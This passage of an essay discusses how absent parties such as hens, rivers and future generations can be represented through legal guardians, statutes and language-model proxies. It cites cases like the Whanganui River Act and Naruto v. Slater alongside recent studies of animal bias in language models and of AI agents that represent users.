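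The regress shows that no procedure has a neutral origin, but founders don't necessarily control everything that follows. The men who voted for women's suffrage couldn't decide how women would vote afterwards, and women could help to repeal laws that those men had passed. A founder's influence can shrink at each step if the people who join later are free to disagree. Hens can't disagree in this way, so in the farm case other people have to do it for them.

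Acceptance by people with opposite aims counts in a procedure's favour. Arbital argues that Alice can't give Carol a moral reason to build an AI around Alice's wishes instead of Bob's, so they may all settle on a method that includes everyone. Similarly, if the producer and the abolitionist both accept a panel of vets, neither can easily claim that the other controls it.

But rivals can agree to something that harms someone else. Two farmers on opposite banks of a stream might both agree to drain their waste into it without asking anyone downstream. Arbital's argument for CEV depends partly on who could support or obstruct the project, and animals can't do either. Agreement between rivals is therefore good evidence that a procedure doesn't simply serve one of them, but much weaker evidence that it is fair to an absent party.

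People may also choose fairer rules if they don't know whom the rules will help. Arbital notes that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer. If the owner has to set the panel's rules before anyone examines the flock, he can't pick the rule that excuses this year's foot sores. But he can still predict that a rule treating painless death as harmless will suit him every year. Baum gives the example of American parties, whose positions on statehood for the District of Columbia coincide with their own interests.

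The farm could avoid this by drawing lots among several defensible standards. The owner might then not know until the draw whether the panel would follow best interests or substituted judgment. He could no longer pick the standard that suited him, although somebody would still have to decide which standards were defensible enough to include.

Bad initial rules can be revised later, but absent parties can't always take part in the revision. Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, distinguishes between including people in decisions and letting them determine the rules that structure the political system. Beckman argues that a proxy may be able to include future people in decisions, but that future people cannot have the power to determine those rules.

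Future people can change the rules they inherit, but that helps only if the damage is reversible, and hens will never be able to revise anything.

Review can also make things worse for an absent party. The American government gave future people more weight when it lowered its discount rate in 2023, then reversed this by raising the rate in 2025. Making such rules harder to change would limit the influence of whoever is in power, but it would also preserve the first designer's values.

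A designer could make change easier in one direction than in the other. For example, strengthening the hens' protection might take a simple majority, while weakening it would take two-thirds. This would make it harder for a later government to abandon the hens, but the voting rule would also build in the designer's view of whether too little protection is a worse mistake than too much.

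## Guardians with limited powers and enforceable duties

The trustee in the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726) held the lease of a market on behalf of a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hand over the lease and the profits, although the child could not have obtained them. He reasoned that if trustees could keep any lease that a landlord refused to renew for a child, they would seldom get one renewed for the child, so he did not need to find that this trustee had cheated.

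The child could not supervise his trustee, so English judges restricted what trustees could do and enforced the restrictions themselves. Here, a *guardian* means an advocate or trustee whose purpose, powers and duties other people have fixed by law or charter and can enforce. A guardian for hens may have strong opinions about them, but she can't redefine her job, and someone can take her to court or dismiss her if she departs from it.

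### Loyalty and care

The *duty of loyalty* requires a guardian to act only for the party she represents. She would breach it if she took the egg farmer's money to keep quiet about ammonia. The *duty of care* requires her to do the job with reasonable attention and skill, which includes finding out the relevant facts. She would breach it if she never visited the hens, even if she was fond of them.

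Motives are hard to prove, so the law also includes conflict-of-interest rules. If the guardian's brother sells feed, the rules bar her from deciding on his contract, or make her disclose the connection and let someone else decide, so nobody has to work out whether she favoured him. A court can also replace a trustee who breaks the rules, if someone asks it to.

Loyalty and conflict rules mainly prevent bias that comes from the guardian's own interests. They do little to prevent projection, since most of the relatives who mispredicted patients' wishes were presumably loyal. The duty of care helps more. Under it, the trustee who kept voting for dim lamps would have to explain to a judge why he ignored an experiment in which the hens chose the bright room, and his certainty that they liked the dark would be a poor defence.

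Judges usually ask whether a reasonable guardian could have made a decision, not whether they would have made it themselves. During a bird flu outbreak, a guardian who meets her duties of loyalty and care to a flock of hens might keep them indoors or let them out, and a court might accept either. Those duties rule out the worst choices, and she picks among the rest.

### Deciding, delaying and being heard

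How much harm a bad guardian can do depends on her powers. A trustee can make decisions, while an advocate can only be heard. A power to delay falls between the two. It lets a guardian hold up a plan for a limited time so that other people can object or its supporters can reconsider.

Vink (2019), in *The open society and its animals*, considers giving a committee that would represent animals alongside a parliament either a veto or only the power to advise. With a veto, the committee could make sure that animals' interests always counted, but it could also strike down a law that did animals only slight harm and people a great deal of good, and parliament could not correct the decision. A committee that could only advise could neither guarantee that animals' interests counted nor block such a law.

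A legislature could compromise by allowing a veto only when a law threatens animals' fundamental interests. Vink objects that somebody would have to judge whether the threat was real. Parliament would tend to deny it and the committee to affirm it, so a court would have to settle a political argument. The political theorist Tine Stein proposed another compromise, an ecological council that could suspend legislation but not block it permanently. Suspending a bill shortly before an election might still amount to a final veto.

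A guardian's powers can also be limited by subject. Vink argues that trustees for animals would have no mandate to vote on the retirement age, because animals have no interest in it. A trustee with an ordinary seat in parliament could use that seat to promote her own views on pensions.

### Two guardians for a river

The Whanganui River in New Zealand has guardians with all of these features except a power to delay. Parliament created their office in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which settled historical claims against the Crown by Whanganui iwi, the Māori tribes of the river. The Act makes the river a legal person, Te Awa Tupua, and defines it as "an indivisible and living whole" that includes physical and metaphysical elements.

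Two people share the office of Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face". The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and the environment minister nominates the other. Each side must tell the other whom it has in mind and invite comments before they jointly appoint both people. According to NZ Herald, the office represents neither the Crown nor the iwi.

The guardians must act in the river's interests and consistently with four values written into the Act. They must set up ways to report to the iwi and publish an annual report with audited accounts, which a minister presents to parliament. They serve for three years, and their nominators can remove them early only if both sides agree. Guardians who act in good faith are not personally liable for what they do in the role. Courts can rule on how to interpret and implement the Act.

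The guardians have more power over the riverbed than over the water. The Act transferred the Crown's share of the bed to Te Awa Tupua, so the guardians act as landowner of that share, and someone who wants to use it may need their consent. Nobody needs their consent to take, dam or divert the water, or to discharge into it, though they may have a right to be heard if the permitting authority decides that an application affects them. The Act also left existing permits and private property rights in place.

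Depending on the statute, other officials must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and values or have "particular regard" to them. When they write a decision or report, they must explain how they did so. They still have discretion, so they can give the river's values great weight, or comply with the duty and still decide against the guardians.

The first guardians, Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira, took office in 2017. Turia stepped down in 2021, and RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River* reports that Keria Ponga replaced her. The fixed term had already caused trouble by 2020, when the Office of the Minister for Māori Crown Relations, in *Modifying the current appointment term of Te Pou Tupua*, asked the cabinet to change it through an emergency power meant for epidemics. The New Zealand Parliament amended the Act in 2022 so that guardians whose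 term has expired stay on until someone reappoints or replaces them. In 2024, Parliament twice revised the list of statutes under which officials must provide for the river's values, and it revised the list again in August 2025.

Joint appointment stops either side from installing or removing a guardian alone. Since the 2022 amendment, a side that liked the present guardians could in principle keep them in office by refusing to agree on successors. Nothing suggests that anyone has done this, but the possibility shows how a sensible repair to one rule can weaken another, here the three-year limit.

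### Guardians for future generations

National offices for future people have generally had less secure positions. *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (Rose, 2024) finds that such bodies often lack "teeth when ignored", which is similar to what Averchenkova and colleagues found. Governments have also dismantled a higher share of independent guardians than of the other types.

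Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 law. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for a single seven-year term. The commissioner can review how public bodies plan for the long term and make recommendations. Those bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way of meeting the aim. The commissioner is therefore entitled to an answer but cannot veto a decision.

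The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport. The first minister cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental effect. Howe may have influenced the decision, but the first minister might have cancelled it for those reasons anyway. That year, campaigners tried to use the 2015 law to fight a school closure. A High Court judge refused to let the case proceed, on the grounds that the law's duties were too general and aspirational to enforce in that way. Derek Walker succeeded Howe in 2023, for a term that runs until 2030.

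Hungary's parliament gave its ombudsman for future generations stronger powers. It elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, to the post in 2008. He could investigate complaints and go to court to stop environmental damage. In 2012, a reform replaced this independent office with a deputy under a general ombudsman. The deputy can propose that the general ombudsman investigate or bring a case, but the general ombudsman decides. This weaker arrangement has lasted much longer than the independent office did.

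Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up its Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and put a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge. He could demand information from public bodies, comment on bills, and delay bills by asking for time to prepare his comments. Some members complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and in 2010 it abolished the post.

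In both Hungary and Israel, the office with the most power to obstruct others lasted only a few years. Two cases can't show that this power was the reason, and Hungary's government was also rewriting the constitution at the time. But they illustrate a weakness in the comparison with trust law. A private trustee answers to a court, and the people he inconveniences can't normally abolish his post. A guardian of future people may have to obstruct the parliament that created her office, and the people she represents can't object if it is closed.

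The river's guardians have more protection in practice, because living people would object to losing them. Whanganui iwi negotiated the settlement, have a say in appointments and could accuse the Crown of breaking its word. Hens and the people of 2100 have no such allies unless others choose to act for them.

### The monkey selfie

When an absent party has no guardian, someone may volunteer to represent it. In 2011, macaques on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi photographed themselves with a camera that belonged to David Slater, a British wildlife photographer. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an American campaign group, sued him in 2015 on behalf of a macaque named Naruto, arguing that Naruto owned the copyright. PETA acted as Naruto's *next friend*, the legal term for someone who sues on behalf of a party who can't. Slater disputed that Naruto was the monkey in the picture.

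American courts expect a next friend to have a significant relationship with the party and to be truly dedicated to that party's interests. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a federal appeals court held that PETA had not shown such a relationship with Naruto, a macaque. The court was also suspicious of PETA's conduct after a hearing that went badly. PETA reached a settlement with Slater, to which Naruto was not a party, and Slater agreed to give a quarter of his future earnings from the pictures to charities that protect the macaques' habitat. PETA and Slater then asked the court to drop the appeal and erase a lower court's ruling against Naruto.

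The judges wrote that PETA seemed to be using Naruto as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals". They refused to drop the case and ruled that animals can't sue under the US Copyright Act.

The judges had somewhat better evidence than Hartwich had for his charge of ventriloquism, because PETA's interests and Naruto's visibly differed. Erasing the ruling would help a group that wanted to bring similar cases but do little for Naruto. This evidence is not proof, however. The judges made their remark in a footnote and had not held a trial about PETA's motives, and a macaque probably benefits more from a protected forest than from a copyright.

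An official guardian who shared PETA's opinions would have had less freedom to act on them. When someone settles a child's lawsuit, a judge commonly has to approve the terms. A similar rule for animals would have required PETA to explain what Naruto stood to gain from the settlement. But if a court rejects self-appointed representatives, the animal has no one to represent it unless the law provides someone else.

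### What a river wants

Guardianship limits the guardian's discretion, but somebody has to write the limits. Suppose a company wants to divert one of a river's streams into a hydropower station. The diversion would cut the river's flow by a tenth without harming its fish, and the company would pay to restore wetlands elsewhere. A guardian who thought the river's interest lay in its flow would object, while one who cared about fish might accept the deal. A guardian who cared about what the river means to the people who live with it might refuse any amount of restored wetland, because those people regard the river as an ancestor and the diversion would cut off part of it.

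A river has no feelings or preferences that anyone could test, so studying the Whanganui could not show which of these guardians was right. That depends largely on the Act, whose four values include the river's unity from the mountains to the sea and the saying "I am the River and the River is me", which expresses the inalienable connection between the iwi and the river. A guardian who considered only trout would therefore be neglecting her duty.

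Even so, the Act leaves her plenty of room for interpretation. It defines health and well-being to include environmental, social, cultural and economic health, which could support an argument for or against a power station. Her power over the use of water is more limited. Genesis Energy already diverts water from the river's headwaters, and the Act preserves existing permits. It also gives the company one of up to 17 seats on the group that writes the strategy for the river. The Crown and the iwi had therefore settled much of the dispute over water, the most valuable one, before the first guardians took office.

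Rules for choosing guardians also carry values. Nominators must be satisfied that a guardian has *mana*, a Māori concept of authority and standing, as well as skill and experience. Vink discusses a proposal to draw representatives of future people from the environmental movement, and an objection to it by the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli. Such a rule selects people who care about the future, but it also selects those who want to conserve nature and leaves out those who think genetically modified crops would do future people more good. A rule that seems to test only whether candidates care about future people can therefore settle a dispute about what would benefit them.

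The same thing can happen with numbers. In the earlier example, the policy that helps people and harms hens passes only if a hen's weight is below 0.2. If a legislature told the hens' guardian to use a weight between 0.25 and 0.5, every guardian would reject the policy. The legislature's values would determine that decision, whatever the guardian's own values were.

### Whether moving the choice into a statute helps

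Vink thinks such arrangements mostly move the problem elsewhere. A legislature could give animals' trustees detailed instructions, but nobody could foresee every situation, and legislators who depend on human voters would write the instructions to suit people. It could instead tell the trustees simply to represent animals, but a court would then have to decide what animals' interests are before judging whether the trustees had served them. A review board would need members who cared about animals, and choosing them would raise the same difficulties as choosing the trustees.

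This seems right about where the values come from, but a statute can still be an improvement. People can read it before anyone applies it, and critics can point to the words they object to. A court can also hold a guardian to it even if the government likes what she is doing. None of this is possible if the owner of the egg farm gives his vet private instructions over the phone.

Vink asks for near certainty that a corruptible trustee could not abuse her power. Human institutions seldom achieve that for anyone. Children's trustees sometimes steal, and courts still appoint them because the alternatives are worse. It may be more useful to ask whether the rules make abuse rarer or easier to detect. Joint appointment, audited accounts and conflict-of-interest rules probably do both, though the four offices described here are too few and too different to measure how much.

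Legislatures can also amend a statute, which can help or harm those who can't take part. New Zealand's parliament used this power to stop a guardian's office from falling vacant, and Israel's used it to abolish such an office. Amendment is most likely to improve a statute when someone it affects can complain about it. The iwi can complain if the river's four values come to misrepresent their relationship with it. Hens can't, but preference tests can expose a bad rule about perches. Neither check exists for a rule about what people in 2150 are owed.

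### Redundant or dangerous

Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan (2024), in *Representing Animals*, argue that animals should not have human representatives who vote on their behalf. They respond to proposals such as having a neutral committee of scientists, appointed by agreement between political parties, vote on questions affecting animals. Supporters say this would work because animals' interests are fairly simple.

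Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan argue that representatives for animals are either redundant or dangerous. If animals' interests are clear, people can list them in advance and protect them in a constitution, which leaves representatives nothing to deliberate about. If the interests are unclear, a vote on them lets people with other motives decide against the animals.

They give some examples of the danger. Portuguese bullfighters say that they are the bull's true representatives and that it feels excitement in the ring, not pain. Factory farmers could also claim to represent their animals. Representatives chosen by a majority might share its prejudices. They might condemn people who eat dogs but accept pig farms, or neglect rats because people dislike them.

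The political theorist Robert Garner, in *Can Democracy Ever Favour Animal Advocacy?*, is more hopeful. He expects genuine deliberation to weaken the influence of those who profit from animals, so advocates who are sure of their case should not fear it. The disagreement may arise partly because Garner describes a debate in which arguments matter more than money, while Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan worry about countries where companies lobby hard and laws restrict what people may say about farms.

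The dilemma is a strong objection to a committee that votes on whether animals should have basic protection, but a weaker one to a guardian whose purpose the law has already fixed. Even if everybody agrees that ammonia harms hens, somebody still has to notice that the fans in a particular hen house have broken, then complain and perhaps go to court. A guardian who does this isn't redundant, even though she never deliberates about whether hens should be protected.

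The danger also depends on the representative's powers. A representative with a vote can cast it for smaller cages, but a guardian who can only enforce existing rules and object to new plans can't lower the hens' protection herself. She can still do some harm by staying silent, because the farmer can then tell customers that the hens' guardian didn't object.

Many questions are also too unclear to list in a constitution, but some answers to them are still better than others. A guardian can learn a lot about bedding from preference tests, for instance, and may change her view after new ones. A fixed list would then be out of date, and an open vote might ignore the evidence.

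Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan add that parents and close relatives make good representatives because they know the person well and care about them, whereas an appointed official lacks that bond with an animal. But even relatives often mistake their own wishes for a patient's. On an egg farm, the farmer may well know the hens best, but also has the strongest reason to override their interests.

### Protections that need no spokesman

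Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan want animals to have constitutional rights, including rights to life and to freedom from harm, instead of representatives. They think people should leave most animals alone rather than vote on whether a cage should measure 10 or 15 square metres. Vink also concludes that legal protection is more promising than seats in parliament, because judges, unlike politicians, must be impartial.

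A fixed rule can make projection less of a problem. Suppose the law limits ammonia in hen house air to 20 parts per million. An inspector can check this with a meter and doesn't have to imagine what the hens would say. If the reading was 35, the egg producer and the abolitionist would have to agree that the farm had broken the law.

The Whanganui settlement also contains a fixed protection. Nobody, including the guardians, may sell or mortgage the part of the riverbed that the Crown transferred to Te Awa Tupua, although the guardians can grant leases of less than 35 years. The ban protects the river from guardians who are corrupt or mistaken.

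But someone had to choose 20 parts per million. If new research showed that 10 parts harmed hens' lungs, the rule would still permit 20 until someone persuaded the legislature to change it. A right to life would build in even more of the designer's values, because it would settle in the abolitionist's favour the dispute over whether a painless death harms a hen. It would also probably end egg farming in its present form, since farms slaughter hens once their laying declines.

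Vink's move from politics to law also faces an objection that Vink raised against trustees. Judges are probably more impartial than politicians once rules exist, but they still need those rules. If legislators are too dependent on human voters to write fair instructions for an animal's trustee, they may also be too dependent to write fair rights for the animal. And if judges should not decide whether a trustee has served animals' interests, it is hard to see how they could avoid similar questions when one animal's right conflicts with another's, or with a person's livelihood.

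Fixed protections also need someone to enforce them. Hens can't report a farm or hire a lawyer, so even a constitutional right depends on an inspector, a charity or a guardian to bring the case. Whoever does this needs the power to complain when a farmer violates the protection, but doesn't have to say what hens want.

A legislature could therefore combine the two, much as Beyleveld and colleagues would combine a court with an advisory council. It could set a minimum for clean air, food and treatment for injuries, which a guardian could enforce but not waive. Above the minimum, she could argue for better perches or more space, and the farmer would have to answer her. Her own opinions would then have the most influence on these further improvements, where she could not force him to act. Legislators would still choose the minimum, and they might set it so low that the farm already met it.

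## Language models as proxies

A country with thousands of egg farms would need a great many guardians to notice every broken fan. A language model could read every farm's sensor data and weekly plans for much less money, and it has no family ties to the industry. But the people who wrote its training text, its developers, its raters and whoever gives it instructions all affect what it writes, and few of them will have thought much about hens.

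### Where the values enter

A language model first learns by predicting text from an enormous collection chosen by its developer, but the values in that text come mostly from the millions of people who wrote it for other purposes. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classed using animals for fur as wrong more often (49%) than using them for meat (28%), a pattern similar to attitudes in Western societies.

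Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that the training text and later training on human preferences both contribute, but their tests couldn't separate their effects. An egg producer might also think 34% was too high, so the score alone doesn't show that the models are wrong about animals. It does suggest that a model asked to speak for hens would start from views close to those of people who eat hens.

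Developers can add their own text to a model's training data. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes a collection meant to teach models how people, the rest of the living world and AI systems depend on each other. Its creators allowed no document that presents the absence of humans as a good outcome, and they manually removed source material that implied this. Most people would probably support that rule, but a model trained on the collection might be less likely to report, as proxy for a wetland, that it would do better if everyone left.

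The developer may also have another model write the training documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who trained a model to be more compassionate towards animals, had three models each write a set of documents from identical templates. The trained model scored 46.7% on their compassion test with documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with Grok-4-Fast. They trained only once on each set, so the gaps may be partly due to chance. Still, a designer who chose the writing model by price could unknowingly change how much weight the proxy gives to hens' interests.

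The developer also recruits and instructs human raters, whose preferences can shape how a proxy answers as well as what it favours. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, notes that training on these preferences tends to reward answers that seem helpful, reasonable and decisive. A proxy trained this way may give a firm recommendation about people in 2150 when it would be more honest to say that nobody knows.

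Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long set of principles for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. Anyone can read and criticise these principles, unlike the training text. The constitution tells Claude to care about people other than its users, but this doesn't make Claude their proxy. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution also counts the interests of non-human beings among the things to weigh, but doesn't specify how much they weigh against a person's, which is the number w that decided the hens' case earlier.

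Whoever deploys the model then writes a prompt that sets its role. On the egg farm, this could be the owner or the software company. Someone also has to choose which absent parties the model represents, and may leave that choice to the model.

### Letting the model choose who is missing

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their university greener. The students spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while a tool transcribed the conversation. GPT-4o then read the transcript, invented three people whose views were missing, and wrote what each would object to. Common characters included the owner of a small local business and a member of the university's maintenance staff.

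The students said the tool showed them views they hadn't considered. Two groups proposed questions about the cost to small businesses that closely resembled the tool's suggestions, although the students didn't use most of its questions. The students also reported more empathy with people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions, and Fulay and Roy had no control group.

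The model chose the characters, but the designers' prompt had largely limited it to living humans. The prompt asked for people who weren't undergraduates, including at least one with little interest in sustainability, and required an age, income, profession and political leaning for each. Climate policy also affects animals and people not yet born, but animals have no professions and nobody knows what future people will earn.

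The business owners and maintenance staff were close enough to invite, but Fulay and Roy didn't ask any of them whether the characters spoke for them. One student worried that the tool could become a poor substitute for bringing in a wider range of people. Saward likewise warns that speaking for people can silence them, and this warning is more pressing when using a proxy is much easier than inviting real people.

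### What a prompt can change

The clearest measurement of a prompt's effect comes from *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models drove tractors through a simulated corn field where animals wandered. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 of about 200 units of fuel. Each tractor had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting any animals.

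One set of instructions said that the team's score depended on crops, teamwork and morality, but did not define morality or mention animals. With these instructions, five of the six models that reason before answering drove over fewer than 6% of the animals in their way. When the researchers removed morality from the instructions, all six drove over more than 84%. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

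The person who wrote the instructions therefore decided whether the models' moral views would count, but the view that a moral driver swerves for a pig came from the models' training. So either designer, the one who wrote the instructions or the one who trained the models, could have changed the outcome.

The effect was also easy to weaken by accident. With four extra points about how the tractor worked, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 18% of the animals instead of 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over 39% instead of 4%. Neutral text of the same length made no difference. An engineer who added a few technical notes about fans to the hens' proxy could unintentionally halve the weight it gives the hens.

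All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are somebody's property. In the tests by Jotautaitė and colleagues, models almost always refused to continue sentences about killing or eating cats, dogs and dolphins, but often continued those about pigs, cows and chickens. The two studies tested different models and didn't group animals in exactly the same way, but a designer still can't assume that a model that objects to harming hens in conversation will avoid harming them when it controls a machine, or that it will also avoid harming wild animals.

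A second experiment, reported in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), gave ten models the more ordinary job of booking outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. A customer in Seville who wanted an authentic spectacle, for example, could get a bullfight or a flamenco show. Random booking would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the others between 19% and 40%. The comparison with random booking is a little harsh, because the researchers had written the harmful option to be the closest match to each request. Scores rose by between 17 and 77 percentage points when the prompt gave the model an employer that favours trips good for "the people, animals, and places" they touch.

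The results also varied greatly between animals. Models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time and a marine park in Orlando 1% of the time. They tended to do better on activities whose welfare problems had received more public attention, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense if models learn which harms to avoid from what people write. A language model would then be a better proxy for animals that already have human advocates than for those that have none.

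A proxy that argues well may still have little effect on a decision. *Exploring a biocentric LLM-based assistant in environmental decision-making* (Felix, Correia and Pedroso-Roussado, 2026) describes an experiment with an assistant trained on ecological data about the Tagus Estuary in Portugal and designed to put the estuary's ecology first. People chose a site for an imaginary university campus with advice from either this assistant or one that put human interests first. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, but those who had used the estuary's assistant gave more environmental reasons for theirs.

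Better reasons could help the estuary later, if people have to defend them in public and find that they don't support their choice. They could also make things worse, because a planner who would have built on the marsh anyway can use them to claim that he carefully considered the birds.

### Agents for people who are elsewhere

Language models can also represent living people who are too busy to attend. Habermolt is a public website where each user's AI agent interviews them, keeps notes and joins debates on their behalf. The agent can write an opinion from its notes without contacting the user, or interview the user about the topic first. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods by measuring how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

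Opinions that the platform's agents wrote without contacting the user had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unsupervised began with the words "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all those agents had substantial notes. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were expressing the model's own prior, the view it tends to produce whoever it represents, instead of what they knew about their users.

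If Low and colleagues are right, this is substitution, similar to what relatives do when they know little about a patient's wishes. But the researchers acknowledge that their evidence is only suggestive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who completed one may have had more unusual views to begin with. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree with one another. A better test would be to interview the same users after their agents had written something, then compare their answers with what the agents wrote.

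Interviews aren't neutral either, because the agent chooses the questions and so can influence the view it then reports. Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a parent who leans towards banning social media for under-15s if their agent asks about children's mental health, but against a ban if it asks whether the state should control what teenagers do online.

An agent's manner can affect the outcome as much as its opinions. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 simulated deliberations in which agents for imaginary people discussed how to divide a budget among four priorities for AI safety. Another model wrote the group's final budget. The researchers measured each agent's influence by how close that budget came to what its person wanted:

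similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets).

Suppose someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group gives each priority 25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. Speaking later in each round also helped. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. Two people with equally strong opinions could therefore get different results if their agents ran on different models.

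On the egg farm, the owner could exploit this without changing the hens' welfare standard. He could tell their agent to be brief and agreeable, have it speak first, and run it on a less persuasive model. The agent's position on ammonia would still be right, but these settings would reduce its force, which is the fourth of the designer's decisions.

Anthis and colleagues also had 746 Americans try three ways of contributing to such a budget. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated joining the discussion themselves 7.6 on average, sending an agent 6.9, and having a single model interview them and write the budget 6.1. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, although one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". This suggests that people may accept agents where they can't attend in person, but it doesn't show whether the agents did represent them accurately.

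### Checking with the person represented

Fell tested that confidence with 12 people in Britain, who helped to design agents that would represent their views on home energy use. Each person corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own, and refined the description when the answers didn't match. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agents represented their preferences well.

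The participants and the agents then separately answered questions about new situations. Some agents took the same side as their person every time, while at least one took the opposite side almost every time. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, and no agent chose "neither" when asked whether it supported or opposed a proposal. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on slowing down electric car chargers during shortages of renewable power, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the electricity grid.

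Fell argues that taking part can be an "overtrust engine". People mostly saw the agent succeed, because they fixed it when it failed. They had also helped to build it, and general statements can feel personal to someone who has just watched a machine tailor them. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their view to match. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and people's opinions on unfamiliar topics shift anyway. But no participant could have noticed that the agents all leaned the same way, because each saw only one agent.

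Some of the high agreement between people in Singapore and their medical agents might also have come from people shifting their answers towards the agent's. A designer could test this by recording people's answers before they see the agent's, on questions the agent wasn't trained on.

People also have to check what their agents write. Habermolt lets users edit anything their agents write and sends weekly emails pointing out what they are most likely to disagree with. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform ever revised an opinion. Low and Duys warn that an agent nobody corrects ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

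It is easier to arrange for someone else to correct a model's portrayal of people than for those people to correct it themselves. *OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which simulated stakeholders argue about a policy and the user can challenge or rewrite their arguments. This may well improve the arguments, but it would also let an official edit a tenant's side. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that the affected people must be able to correct how a model represents them and contest how much their views count.

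Researchers can also compare simulated people with real ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) does this with a 2017 deliberative poll on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors in South Korea. Its agents stand in for members of the real panel and go through the same surveys and discussions, which allows a comparison at each stage. The paper distinguishes between looking like a deliberation, matching the population's opinions, and changing one's mind for similar reasons. A simulation could do the first but fail at the others, and someone who read only the transcript might not notice.

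None of this is possible for hens. If an animal charity's staff spent an afternoon refining an agent for the flock, they might end up as confident as Fell's participants, but nobody could survey the hens to find out whether the staff were wrong.

### Running the same proxy twice

A model's large advantage over a human proxy is that it can assess the same data repeatedly, starting afresh with different instructions each time. A vet who has heard the producer's instructions can't forget them before following the abolitionist's. The farm could therefore measure how much the designer influences the model's answers by changing the instructions while keeping the hens' condition fixed, then changing the hens' condition while keeping the instructions fixed.

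Suppose it runs each combination 100 times and counts how often the model recommends repairing the fans:

| Instructions | Ammonia at 10 parts per million | Ammonia at 35 parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's | 5 | 90 |
| Abolitionist's | 15 | 94 |

In this invented example, switching designers changes the count by at most 10, while the extra ammonia changes it by about 80, so the advice depends much more on the hens than on the designer. If the farm asked about slaughter instead, the instructions, rather than the data, might determine nearly every answer. The farm would then know to treat the advice about slaughter as the designer's opinion.

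The test detects only the influences that somebody varies. If the model learned from its training text to treat crowding as normal, both sets of instructions could produce the same mistake, and the table would look reassuring. Trying models from several companies helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. On Habermolt, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar (0.747) as those of the platform's own agents. The models that Jotautaitė and colleagues tested also largely agreed on which animals people may use and for what.

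Shared mistakes matter more when more people rely on the same proxy. If a thousand farms each hired a vet, some vets would be too strict and others too lenient. If all the farms used one model that wrongly rated bare wire floors as acceptable, they would all get the same bad advice. Consulting more copies of the model would not remove the shared bias, which was also the problem with the panel of vets trained on crowded farms. The developer could correct the fault everywhere at once, much faster than anyone could retrain a thousand vets. But it could introduce a new fault just as quickly, and the farms might not know that anything had changed.

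Giving the copies different characters doesn't solve this. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that a persona does not make a model a genuine representative of an absent perspective, and that simulated opinions tend to drift back towards the model's usual view as a discussion goes on. On this account, a debate between ten characters played by one model differs in kind from a debate between ten people, however realistic it looks.

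This is a good reason not to count the ten characters' votes, but a weaker reason to ignore their arguments. If one argument from a model playing a hen is that the lamps flicker, the owner can measure the flicker, whether or not the model really took a hen's point of view. A language model therefore seems much safer as an advocate whose claims other people can check than as a trustee with a veto.

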